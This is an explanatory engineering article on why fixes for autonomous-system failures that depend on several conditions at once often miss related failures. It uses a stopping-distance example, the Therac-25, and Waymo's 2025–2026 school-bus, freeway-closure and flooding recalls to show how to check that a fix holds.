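# Fixing failures that depend on many conditions in autonomous systems, and checking that the fix holds

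## Why one fix can miss failures that depend on several conditions at once

An autonomous system is a machine or controller that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each action, such as a robotaxi, a delivery drone or the software that schedules generators on a power grid. Developers tend to find simple failures early, such as those caused by rain alone or darkness alone. The failures that remain once the system is in service often require several conditions at once, such as rain and darkness on the same stretch of road. After an incident, the operator changes something and replays the incident, and the failure does not recur. That replay cannot show whether the change removed the failure or only one occurrence of it. The same question remains about Waymo's robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026.

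*Operating conditions* are the things outside the designer's control that affect the system's behaviour, such as weather, light, road layout and other road users. The *operational design domain* is the set of operating conditions in which a system is declared fit to run. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions among its possible limits. A *parameter* is one measurable variable, such as speed or road friction. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) separates the parameters that a designer can set from those that vary uncontrollably. This distinction matters for repair because an engineer can change only the first kind, such as how fast the vehicle drives in rain.

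### A vehicle that must stop in time

A vehicle travels at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) towards a stationary object in its lane. It detects the object at a distance d, rolls on for half a second before it brakes, and then slows as hard as the road allows. It stops in time if

v²/(2μg) + 0.5v ≤ d

where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The second term is the distance covered during the reaction time. The first is the braking distance, in the form that University of Idaho's *Braking Distance* gives for road design. That formula adds the slope of the road to the friction coefficient, so a 5% descent takes 0.05 off μ.

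Suppose the friction coefficient μ is 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, and the vehicle detects the object at 40 m by day and 25 m by night. Three conditions, each present or absent, give eight combinations.

| Conditions | Stopping distance (m) | Detection distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day, flat | 23.9 | 40 | 16.1 |
| Wet, day, flat | 36.2 | 40 | 3.8 |
| Dry, night, flat | 23.9 | 25 | 1.1 |
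| Dry, day, downhill | 25.1 | 40 | 14.9 |
| Wet, night, flat | 36.2 | 25 | −11.2 |
| Wet, day, downhill | 40.3 | 40 | −0.3 |
| Dry, night, downhill | 25.1 | 25 | −0.1 |
| Wet, night, downhill | 40.3 | 25 | −15.3 |

No single condition makes the vehicle fail, but any two together do. The *interaction order*, the smallest number of conditions that must coincide for a failure to occur, is therefore two. The four rows with a negative margin make up the *failure region*, the set of parameter combinations at which the system fails. In all four, the *symptom*, the failure as seen from outside, is that the vehicle hits the object.

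The conditions combine because they all reduce the same stopping margin. On a dry, flat road by day, the vehicle stops with 16.1 m to spare. Rain reduces that margin by 12.3 m and darkness reduces it by 15 m, so the vehicle can stop in time with either one but not with both. The slope reduces the margin by 1.3 m on a dry road but by 4.1 m on a wet one, because friction is in the denominator of the braking distance formula and the slope's 0.05 is a larger share of the wet road's 0.4 than of the dry road's 0.7. An engineer who measured the slope's effect on dry roads and added it to the effect of rain would predict a safe stop on a wet descent by day, but the vehicle would overrun by 0.3 m.

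Two of the four failures are marginal. On the wet descent by day and the dry descent by night, the vehicle hits the object at 1.35 m/s, about walking pace, compared with 9 to 10 m/s on wet roads at night. Small changes in the assumptions would also move the boundary. The Idaho table gives wet friction as 0.40 at 20 mph but only 0.35 at 30 mph. At 0.35, rain alone would cause a failure, because the vehicle would need 40.3 m to stop on a flat road by day. *Driver, Vehicle, and Roadway Characteristics Related to Driving in Wet Weather*, a US Federal Highway Administration guide about human drivers, notes that rain also makes hazards harder to see, which would shorten d in the formula. The real failure region is likely to be larger and less regular than the eight rows suggest.

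### The patch that the incident suggests

Suppose the vehicle hits something on a wet, flat road at night. Investigators find that it needed 36.2 m to stop but had only 25 m. A *fix* is any change meant to remove a failure, whether a rule, an edit to a neural network, retraining or a limit on operation. The obvious fix here is a speed limit of 12 m/s whenever it is both wet and dark. At that speed the vehicle needs 24.3 m, so it stops in time when the collision is replayed.

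| Failing combination | Stopping distance before (m) | After the patch (m) | Detection distance (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, night, flat | 36.2 | 24.3 | 25 | Stops |
| Wet, night, downhill | 40.3 | 27.0 | 25 | Still hits |
| Wet, day, downhill | 40.3 | 40.3 | 40 | Rule never triggers |
| Dry, night, downhill | 25.1 | 25.1 | 25 | Rule never triggers |

The patch fixes the failure in one of the four combinations of conditions. In a second, the wet descent at night, the vehicle still collides, but at 3.7 m/s instead of 10.2 m/s. The patch does not change the other two failures.

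The *coverage* of the fix is the share of the failure region it removes, weighted by how often the system meets each combination of conditions (its *exposure*), so it can be far from one in four. Suppose the conditions are independent, and in a flat, rainy city the road is wet 30% of the time, dark 30% and downhill 2%. The patch then removes about 90% of the failing encounters. In a dry, hilly city (wet 5%, dark 30%, downhill 40%), the same patch removes about 6%. An operator who developed the rule in the first city and then expanded to the second could have accurate figures from the first showing that it worked.

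Replaying the incident could not expose the problem, because it was the one test the patch was certain to pass. A test on *held-out conditions*, which are used only to check the fix and not to make it, would have exposed the problem immediately. Any of the other three failing rows would have been enough.

An incident can easily suggest a fix that is too narrow, because several different sets of conditions may each be enough to cause the failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproducing a failure from avoiding it. Reproducing it requires a minimal set of conditions that causes the failure with everything else removed. Avoiding it requires a minimal set whose removal from the full failing scene changes the outcome. Neither set can be inferred from the other, because more than one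 set may be sufficient. In the paper's example, a simulated car with a neural controller crashes on a track full of obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two alone would not cause it.

The wet descent at night has the same structure. Before the patch, any two of the three conditions (rain, darkness and slope) are enough to cause a collision. An investigator who finds that the vehicle would not have stopped even on a dry road, because of the darkness and slope, might wrongly conclude that the rain was irrelevant.

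### Four ways a fix falls short

The stopping patch has *partial coverage*, meaning that it fixes only some of the failure region. This is an old problem in ordinary software. In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010) observe that programmers usually test a fix by rerunning the program on the input that triggered the bug, and move on if no error appears. Their example comes from Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter. The first patch for a missing feature handled calls to undefined methods in all but one mode of operation, and the programmer had left a comment admitting that he had no idea what to do in that mode. Gu and colleagues count coverage over inputs, without weighting them by frequency. For neural networks, *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) similarly requires that a good repair also correct unobserved cases in which the model would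 have made the same type of mistake.

Searching for failures by computer can still miss some, because the search may cover as narrow a range of conditions as a single incident does. Dawson and Fan tried several methods that predict failures in simulation and then adjust the design to remove them. The tasks included keeping a swarm of drones in radio contact under uncertain wind and scheduling generators on a grid that might lose transmission lines. They then tested each improved design on 100,000 randomly drawn sets of conditions. On both tasks, two standard methods indicated that the improved design handled every failure they had predicted. One of these methods averages over random conditions, and the other searches locally for bad ones. The random draws showed a long tail of failures that neither method had predicted.

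A fix can also fully correct one defect and leave the symptom in place, because a symptom can have several *failure modes*, or mechanisms by which the system fails. If the vehicle's detector sometimes mistakes a dark object for a shadow, the vehicle will hit the object at 12 m/s just as it would at 15 m/s, and no speed rule based on stopping distance will help. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that gave several patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts that the manufacturer, AECL, was preparing a correction for the software defect behind the accidents at Tyler, Texas, when another overdose occurred at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traced the Yakima overdose to a second software defect. The writer of an internal FDA memo the following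 month accepted that the planned changes would probably correct the Tyler problem, but was not convinced that no other glitches remained. These accidents also required conditions to coincide. An operator had to act within a very narrow window of time, and the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident.

A fix can also cause a *regression*, a failure in a case that the system handled correctly before. Rhino's second patch covered every input that had triggered the original bug but broke other things, and only the third patch worked. Bad fixes of both kinds were common in the projects that Gu and colleagues surveyed. They accounted for 66% to 80% of reopened bugs. Together with their duplicates, they made up 9% of all bugs in the Apache database, which Gu and colleagues consider an undercount. These were conventional programs from before 2010, so the percentages do not apply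 to a learned driving system, but nothing about such a system makes side effects less likely. Even the 12 m/s rule could have side effects. A car that slows to 12 m/s among drivers who stay at 15 m/s creates a difference in speed, and according to FHWA, larger differences raise the potential for conflict between vehicles. Changing the design also probably makes the list of predicted failures out of date, so Dawson and Fan's algorithm alternates between repairing the design and searching for failures again.

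Finally, a fix that works at release may stop working because *conditions change later*. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) names friction, payload, contact conditions and component wear as changes that can invalidate assumptions made during development. On a wet, flat road at night, the patched vehicle stops with only 0.65 m to spare. If worn tyres lower the friction coefficient from 0.40 to 0.38, it needs 25.3 m to stop, which is more than the distance available, and the original incident happens again even though the fix is still running as its author intended.

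These four shortcomings require different evidence. Tests near the incident can reveal partial coverage but may miss a second failure mode. Rerunning cases that used to pass can reveal regressions. No test before release can rule out a later change in the road or the vehicle.

### How combinations multiply

Ten parameters with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute of simulation per combination, a single computer would need almost two years to run them all once, and an eleventh parameter would quadruple that time. Four values is also too coarse for a parameter such as the angle of the sun.

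In an engineered system, a few factors can combine into tens of thousands of contexts. *CPS Engineering* (2021) describes a control system that works in wind gusts and icing and takes commands from a ground station. Its designers anticipated 35 component breakdowns, which could trigger 30 recovery configurations in any of 7 mission phases, while any of 8 commands arrived. These four factors produce at most 35 × 30 × 7 × 8 = 58,800 contexts. That count excludes wind strength and unanticipated breakdowns.

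Because the number of combinations multiplies with each parameter, a fix based on one incident can miss most of the related failures. Suppose that a failure depends on two of the ten parameters, say heavy rain and darkness, and that the other eight, with four possible values each, make no difference. The failure then occurs in 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. The incident report records all ten values for one of them but doesn't show which two matter. A rule that requires all ten values to match removes only that combination. A rule that names the right two but adds one irrelevant detail, such as the type of road, removes a quarter of the failing combinations. Retraining on the recording of the incident carries a similar risk, since the network may learn the irrelevant details along with the relevant ones.

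Each combination of conditions that a fix leaves unaddressed may be rare, but the chance that some combination occurs can still be substantial. In Dawson and Fan's smaller grid model, each of 20 transmission lines has a 5% chance of being out, so two or more are out together in about 26% of random draws. Such combinations can also be dangerous. According to MIT News' *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission*, conventional searches of simulated grids identified one line as the most vulnerable, while Dawson and Fan's method found that losing a second line as well could black out the whole network.

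Most failures seem to depend on only a few conditions at once, which makes the problem more manageable. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a summary by the US standards institute NIST of its studies of software failures, reports that one or two parameters cause most failures, progressively fewer need three or more, and nearly all involve six or fewer. Testers can therefore cover every small combination of values without running every full combination. However, this evidence comes from conventional software, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) caution in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that the argument assumes behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Driving in traffic often does depend on them. The finding is therefore a good reason to start testing a robotaxi with pairs and triples of conditions, but only weak evidence that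 testing those is enough.

### When one fix is enough

A single fix is enough when every failing case depends on one cause and the fix removes it. In the terms of Yaacov and colleagues, some element then belongs to every sufficient set, so removing it breaks them all. In the stopping example, no operating condition qualifies, because none appears in all three pairs, but the parameters that the designer controls do include such an element. All four collisions happen because the vehicle drives too fast to stop within its detection distance. A rule that acted directly on the relation between speed and detection distance, without naming rain or darkness, could address all four.

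Repairing a shared component can also fix several failures at once. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* warns that a shared dependency lets one defect reach every component that relies on it at the same time. If a faulty clock has been sending stale timestamps to the detector, the planner and the brakes, correcting the clock may fix failures that looked unrelated.

Engineers can sometimes add a common point where none existed. The final corrections to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after one pulse, whether the dose came from an editing error, the Yakima defect or a bug still undiscovered. The FDA official who wrote up the case would not say that every software problem was gone, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. A comparison with an earlier machine, the Therac-20,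 is close to a natural experiment and supports this view. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that led to the deaths at Tyler, but its hardware interlocks mitigated the consequences.

The claim that a failure has a single cause needs its own evidence, as the Therac-25 also shows. After an accident at Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a microswitch, although its engineers could neither reproduce the failure nor find anything wrong with the switch. The company changed that part of the design and claimed that this improved safety by five orders of magnitude. The accidents at Tyler and Yakima happened after this change.

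## Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone fixes, 2025–2026

In December 2025, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, also gave a single software cause for its cars driving past stopped school buses. It said an update already installed in every car had removed that cause. More incidents followed, and in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to examine whether the update had worked. By then, cars were also entering closed freeway lanes again, months after Waymo had updated them to recognise construction zones.

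Waymo carried out both fixes as *recalls*, though no car went back to a garage. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe the defect and its remedy to NHTSA. Waymo owns its fleet and had already changed the software or restricted where the cars could drive when it filed. Its filings are the most detailed public account of what went wrong, but they are self-reported and contain no test results. In the school-bus filing, Waymo mentions "successful validation" of the update without saying what it tested.

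### Two pieces of software that failed together

CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* notes that all 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the driver's side, is extended. Waymo reported a defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars detected the bus and stopped, or were stopping, but then set off again while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

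Waymo traced this to an older feature and a new prediction method acting together. The older feature keeps the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The new method predicts what other road users intend to do. It came with the software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature then made the car drive on.

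According to Waymo, the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release, so the release was a regression. The new prediction method would presumably have done no harm here on its own, since a car with no instruction to clear the way has no reason to leave. A developer who tested only one of the two parts could therefore have found nothing wrong.

Waymo changed the car's priorities so that getting out of the way no longer outranks staying still for a school bus with active signals. It could instead have withdrawn the prediction method or removed the feature. The change should prevent failures from this one mechanism in a wide range of conditions, because it doesn't depend on the weather, the road layout or which vehicle the car thinks it is blocking. It does depend on the car recognising that the signals are active. Waymo also doesn't say that the prediction method has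 stopped wrongly judging that the car is blocking something. A car might still make that mistake in another situation where it should wait, although no public evidence shows that this has happened.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept driving. In October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. An internal safety committee approved an unscheduled update on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. The update also included other improvements to how the cars behave around stopped school buses, so even a clear drop in incidents would not show which change caused it.

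Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Miles are a poor measure of exposure because the fleet also drives when school buses aren't running, such as on Saturday nights. Still, a small test fleet could have driven for a long time without encountering this failure.

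### Other causes of the same symptom

NHTSA had opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta. On 22 September, a Waymo car had come out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, passing the crossing arm close to students who were getting off, and continued down the left side past the stop arm.

Waymo attributed that incident to an obstructed view of the bus's signals, which is plausible because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus from the car. If that explanation is right, the November update would not have helped, because giving a stop signal higher priority makes no difference if the car cannot detect it. But the car stopped and then left, which the priority logic also produces. The first case in Waymo's chronology has the same date, although the car in that case only slowed, and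 the filing names no city. It is unclear whether the two descriptions refer to the same event.

If the dates are right, reports from Atlanta going back to May 2025 point more clearly to a separate cause. Waymo says the priority logic misfired only from the August release onwards, so it could not have caused any incidents in May. In October, NHTSA judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, given how far the fleet had driven.

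The best-documented incident after the update took place in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who gives driverless cars information or advice from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No" after a fourth vehicle had passed, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind the car followed it, and there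 was no crash.

This looks like a different failure mode from the one in the recall, much as the Therac-25's overdose at Yakima came from a second software defect. The car had stopped and stayed stopped until it received a wrong answer from Michigan. The failure required both that the software refer the question to a person and that the person get it wrong. Putting the bus ahead of other priority vehicles doesn't help once the car has been told that the bus has no active signals. Tests that varied only weather, light and road layout would probably have missed the problem too, because all three were favourable and the failure depended on the person's reply.

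NTSB's preliminary account, published in March 2026, does not explain why the car needed to query the assistant, what the assistant could see, or whether the vehicles passing the bus influenced the answer. By then, NTSB had not determined a probable cause for this incident or for another in Austin two days later, which involved a bus on a special-needs route.

### What the Austin counts measure

The Austin Independent School District collected most of the public evidence, and its figures appear to conflict with Waymo's. In a November 2025 letter, the district counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. CBS News reported that the district's count had reached 20 by 5 December, and that there had been six more in Atlanta. Waymo's 10 December filing lists only 12.

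| Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Citations that Waymo linked to the priority-vehicle defect, with no city given |
| 19 | Start of the school year to the district's November letter | All passes of stopped Austin school buses by Waymo cars |
| 20 | Start of the school year to 5 December 2025 | The same |
| "Two or three" more | After a test session in early December 2025 | Further Austin violations |
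| 2 | 12 and 14 January 2026 | Austin incidents that NTSB describes, possibly among the "two or three" |

The district counted incidents regardless of cause, while Waymo counted only those it had tied to the defect. Even if all 12 of Waymo's citations came from Austin, eight of the district's 20 incidents fall outside Waymo's count. Waymo may not have finished analysing some of those eight, and others may have had causes that the update was not meant to address.

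Austin ISD was especially alarmed that five of its 19 incidents came after 5 November, when Waymo had written to say that software updates were in place. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The five are weak evidence against the fix, though, because installation ran from 5 to 17 November, and some or all of these cars may still have been running the old software. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about the district's letter on 24 November in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, so the five incidents happened within 19 days. The old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about four in that time, so five indicates neither a rise nor a fall.

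The later incidents are harder to dismiss. The district told CBS News that the twentieth incident happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, and the January incidents happened about two months after the last car received the update.

Waymo maintained throughout that the update had worked. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars were now "better than human drivers in this important area". Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but neither the filing nor Peña's statement gives the figures. Doing better than human drivers also wouldn't show that the update had fixed the defect. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same school bus, so a robotaxi could do better than the surrounding traffic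 and still have a defect that the fix had missed.

Austin ISD had asked for a much less targeted fix, which was for Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This would have prevented most encounters with the buses whatever was causing the failures, including causes nobody had found yet, but it would have stopped service during the busiest hours. Waymo refused. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Phil Koopman, quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

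The two sides did agree to hold a test session. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for the four-hour session. Hafezizadeh, whose staff had provided the buses, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations."

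Those violations do not show that a fix built on the session failed, because Waymo has not said when, or whether, the data led to new software. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described the session as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" and said it was still reviewing what it had learned. The description suggests that Waymo was now interested in how its cars recognise a bus's signals, as well as what they do afterwards. Using seven makes of bus is a sensible way to vary those signals. A parking lot is less useful for reproducing something like the January incident, in which a stream of other vehicles ignored the bus and a remote worker gave the wrong answer.

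### What the recall query can and cannot show

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 to investigate whether Waymo's school-bus recall remedy was adequate. Opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. The agency said it acted because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the 3,067 in the original filing. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives the lower figure as the number of vehicles Waymo updated, but does not explain the difference.

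The update could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was four times as long. Installation finished 89 days after the August release, and the query opened 354 days later. If the update had had no effect, and the cars had met school buses equally often throughout, about 80% of the incidents would have come after it. If only slightly more than half did, the daily rate fell by nearly three-quarters.

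That calculation is too simple to give the real reduction. The summer holidays fall entirely in the later period, so it had fewer school days than the calendar suggests, and the true rate on those days was higher. Growth in the fleet's driving would have the opposite effect, since more cars meet more buses. Any incidents from before August 2025 would lengthen the first period. The missing figure is the number of stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update. Without it, a majority is compatible with either a large or a small improvement, though not with the claim that the update ended the problem.

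Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had "received no citations since March 2026". This is potentially strong evidence of improvement, because at the autumn 2025 rate Austin alone would have had about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it and someone issues the ticket, and the first known case of the original defect, in September 2025, led to no citation. Waymo also does not say what changed around March. Its wording suggests that citations continued until about then, some four months after the November update, so a later change to the software or to remote assistance may explain part of the improvement.

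NHTSA also intends to identify what caused the incidents after the remedy, which matters more for anyone who has to make the next fix. If the priority logic still misfires in some situations, the update covered only some cases. If the cars or remote assistants are misreading the buses' signals, the update may have worked as intended on a different failure mode. A later release could also have brought the old behaviour back. Detailed public evidence exists for only one incident, on 12 January, and the investigation into it was still open when NTSB published.

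### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo launched its freeway service in 2025. In 2026 it changed its software or operating limits several times because cars had driven into closed lanes, but cars entered closed lanes again after each change. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended in July, covers the spring events. The most detailed account of the autumn events is *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, which draws on Waymo's filings of 19 November and on the car site Carscoops.

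| What Waymo changed in 2026 | Later entries into closed lanes |
|---|---|
| From 20 April, after six entries in Phoenix: a temporary restriction on freeway driving, then new operating measures for closures | 18 May: seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May: another freeway restriction; 16 to 29 June: new software across the fleet | 1 October to 6 November: eight cars |
| 6 November: tighter limits on where the cars could operate | 9 November: three cars |

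The April and May events had at least partly different causes. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. Better information about scheduled closures could plausibly prevent that. In the Bay Area, cars already on the freeway drove between the cones that separated them from a closed lane. Waymo said the software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. It didn't say how many of the seven cars failed in each way.

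A car that recognises the zone but enters it to get away from something else needs its priorities reordered, much like the cars that left a school bus to stop blocking it. A car that doesn't recognise the zone needs better perception. The June software addressed both problems, and also made the car slow down once it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Slowing down could limit the harm to riders when the first two repairs fail. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May, recalls that it sped up with signs and police lights in view. But unlike the Therac-25's hardware circuit, which didn't depend on the software, this safeguard works only if the car recognises the zone, which some of the cars had failed to do.

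Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its filing, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. A gradual return over those weeks would fit both dates, since Waymo was installing the software until 29 June.

The autumn incidents suggest that the June fix covered only some kinds of lane closure, but they don't prove it. According to Tiền Phong, the first eight cars failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. Waymo's June recall was about construction zones, which don't include lanes that police have closed after a crash. Its November recall was about closed freeway lanes in general, a wider description that may reflect what the company had learned. But some of the failures happened in conditions that the June fix had specifically targeted. Cones had also marked the closures in May, and the three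 cars on 9 November drove into a coned-off construction zone.

Waymo's cars may also have encountered more closures in the autumn. Engadget reports that Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August. If its cars drove more freeway miles as a result, they would have met more closures. The June software could therefore have made each car much less likely to enter a closed lane, even though the total fell only from 13 in the spring to 11 in the autumn. Nobody outside the company can check this without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

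Even the raw totals are hard to interpret, because the incidents come in clusters. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and all seven of the Bay Area events happened on another. The cars run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next to arrive is likely to mishandle it too. An engineer therefore learns less about the range of failing conditions from seven cars entering the same few lanes than from seven entries at unrelated sites.

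California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, cites a DMV spokesman as saying the three cars entered the zone on 5 November. Tiền Phong reports that three cars entered on 9 November, after Waymo had tightened its limits on 6 November. These may be separate events, or one of the dates may be wrong. Only an entry on 9 November would show that the tighter limits had failed too.

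The patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 were conducting a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo's June software had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If the car on Interstate 280 wasn't in one, the improvement would not have applied.

The order stays in force until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations", according to ABC Audio's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). This goes beyond proof that the Burlingame incident would not recur. Waymo pointed out that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended driverless freeway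 service in its other markets. On 20 November it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, 19 November, for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer was directing traffic. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that both recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. In the May collision that led to the second recall, a car obeyed an officer's signal to stop. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view, and when the junction ahead cleared, the car drove off and hit another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports Waymo's explanation that the software had not kept applying the officer's instruction while he was out of sight. The car stops correctly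 and leaves too soon in both this defect and the school-bus one, but the mechanisms are different, and a rule about priority vehicles would not have prevented the May collision. Waymo had finished installing an update for the police-direction defect on 6 November.

### Flooded roads

A smaller case shows the limits of keeping cars away from a hazard without changing how they respond to it. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day with weather-related restrictions and map changes that kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It described this as an interim remedy for all 3,791 vehicles and said a final one was in development.

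The interim remedy didn't change the cars' underlying behaviour, so its coverage depended on predicting where the water would be. It seems to have fallen short within weeks. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. CBS News doesn't say when each car entered a flooded street or give the speed limits there, so the cars may have met water on fast roads that the restrictions failed to exclude, or on slower streets that the recall never covered.

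## Finding the other conditions under which the system fails

Waymo's filings give the causes its engineers found, but not the other conditions they tested before choosing a fix. Engineers can only design a fix for failures they know about, so what the fix covers depends largely on which conditions they test. An engineer starts by rebuilding the incident in simulation and working out which conditions contributed to the failure, then searches more widely for failures that have not yet appeared in any incident.

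### Rebuilding the incident

An operator normally has the vehicle's own recording of an incident, but outside investigators may have to start from a written report. *TRACE* (2026) describes software that turns NHTSA crash reports into scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each report has 1,000 to 1,500 data fields, some subjective or incomplete, so the software accepts only reports that give the crash location, the road layout and the kind of movement before the crash. These details are enough to place the vehicles, but they can omit values that determine the outcome. In the stopping example, rain alone causes a collision if the wet road's friction coefficient is 0.35, but not if it is 0.40.

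Rebuilding an incident as a set of similar scenes is safer than rebuilding it as a single scene. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) reconstructs crashes in CARLA, connects them to the open-source driving software Autoware, and generates 2,000 randomised versions of each crash that keep its geometry. If most versions of an incident fail, the exact values of the randomised details hardly matter. If only a few fail, the incident depended on some detail that the engineer still has to identify.

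Even an exact replay may not give the same result twice. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) explain in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* that tiny differences in timing and arithmetic can build up during a simulation until a test that previously failed passes. They cite experiments by Amini and colleagues in which "hard" flakiness reached 74% in some driving-test configurations. The engineer should therefore measure how often the replay fails before changing anything. If it fails in 60% of runs, a single run would still pass 40% of the time after a useless change, but five runs in a row would all pass only about 1% of the time.

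### One parameter at a time, then several

Suppose the engineer starts from the collision on a wet, flat road at night and changes one condition at a time. The vehicle stops on a dry road or by day, but still hits the object on a descent. The engineer can correctly conclude that the flat-road collision needed both a wet road and darkness. The vehicle also fails on a wet descent by day and on a dry descent at night, but these tests miss both cases because each differs from the original collision in two conditions. Starting from a dry, flat road by day would be worse, because changing any one condition still lets the vehicle stop, so the tests would find no failures.

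*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the general reason, which is that a factor may have an effect only in combination with another. The framework's alternative is to test all combinations of a low and a high value for each factor and fit a formula that includes products of factors. For rain and slope by day, with each x equal to 1 if the condition is present and 0 if not, the stopping example gives

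margin in metres = 16.1 − 12.3 x_rain − 1.3 x_slope − 2.8 x_rain x_slope

The last term, the interaction, is zero unless both conditions are present, so tests that change one condition at a time from a dry, flat road cannot measure it. Without this term, the formula wrongly predicts that the vehicle has about 2.5 m to spare on the wet descent.

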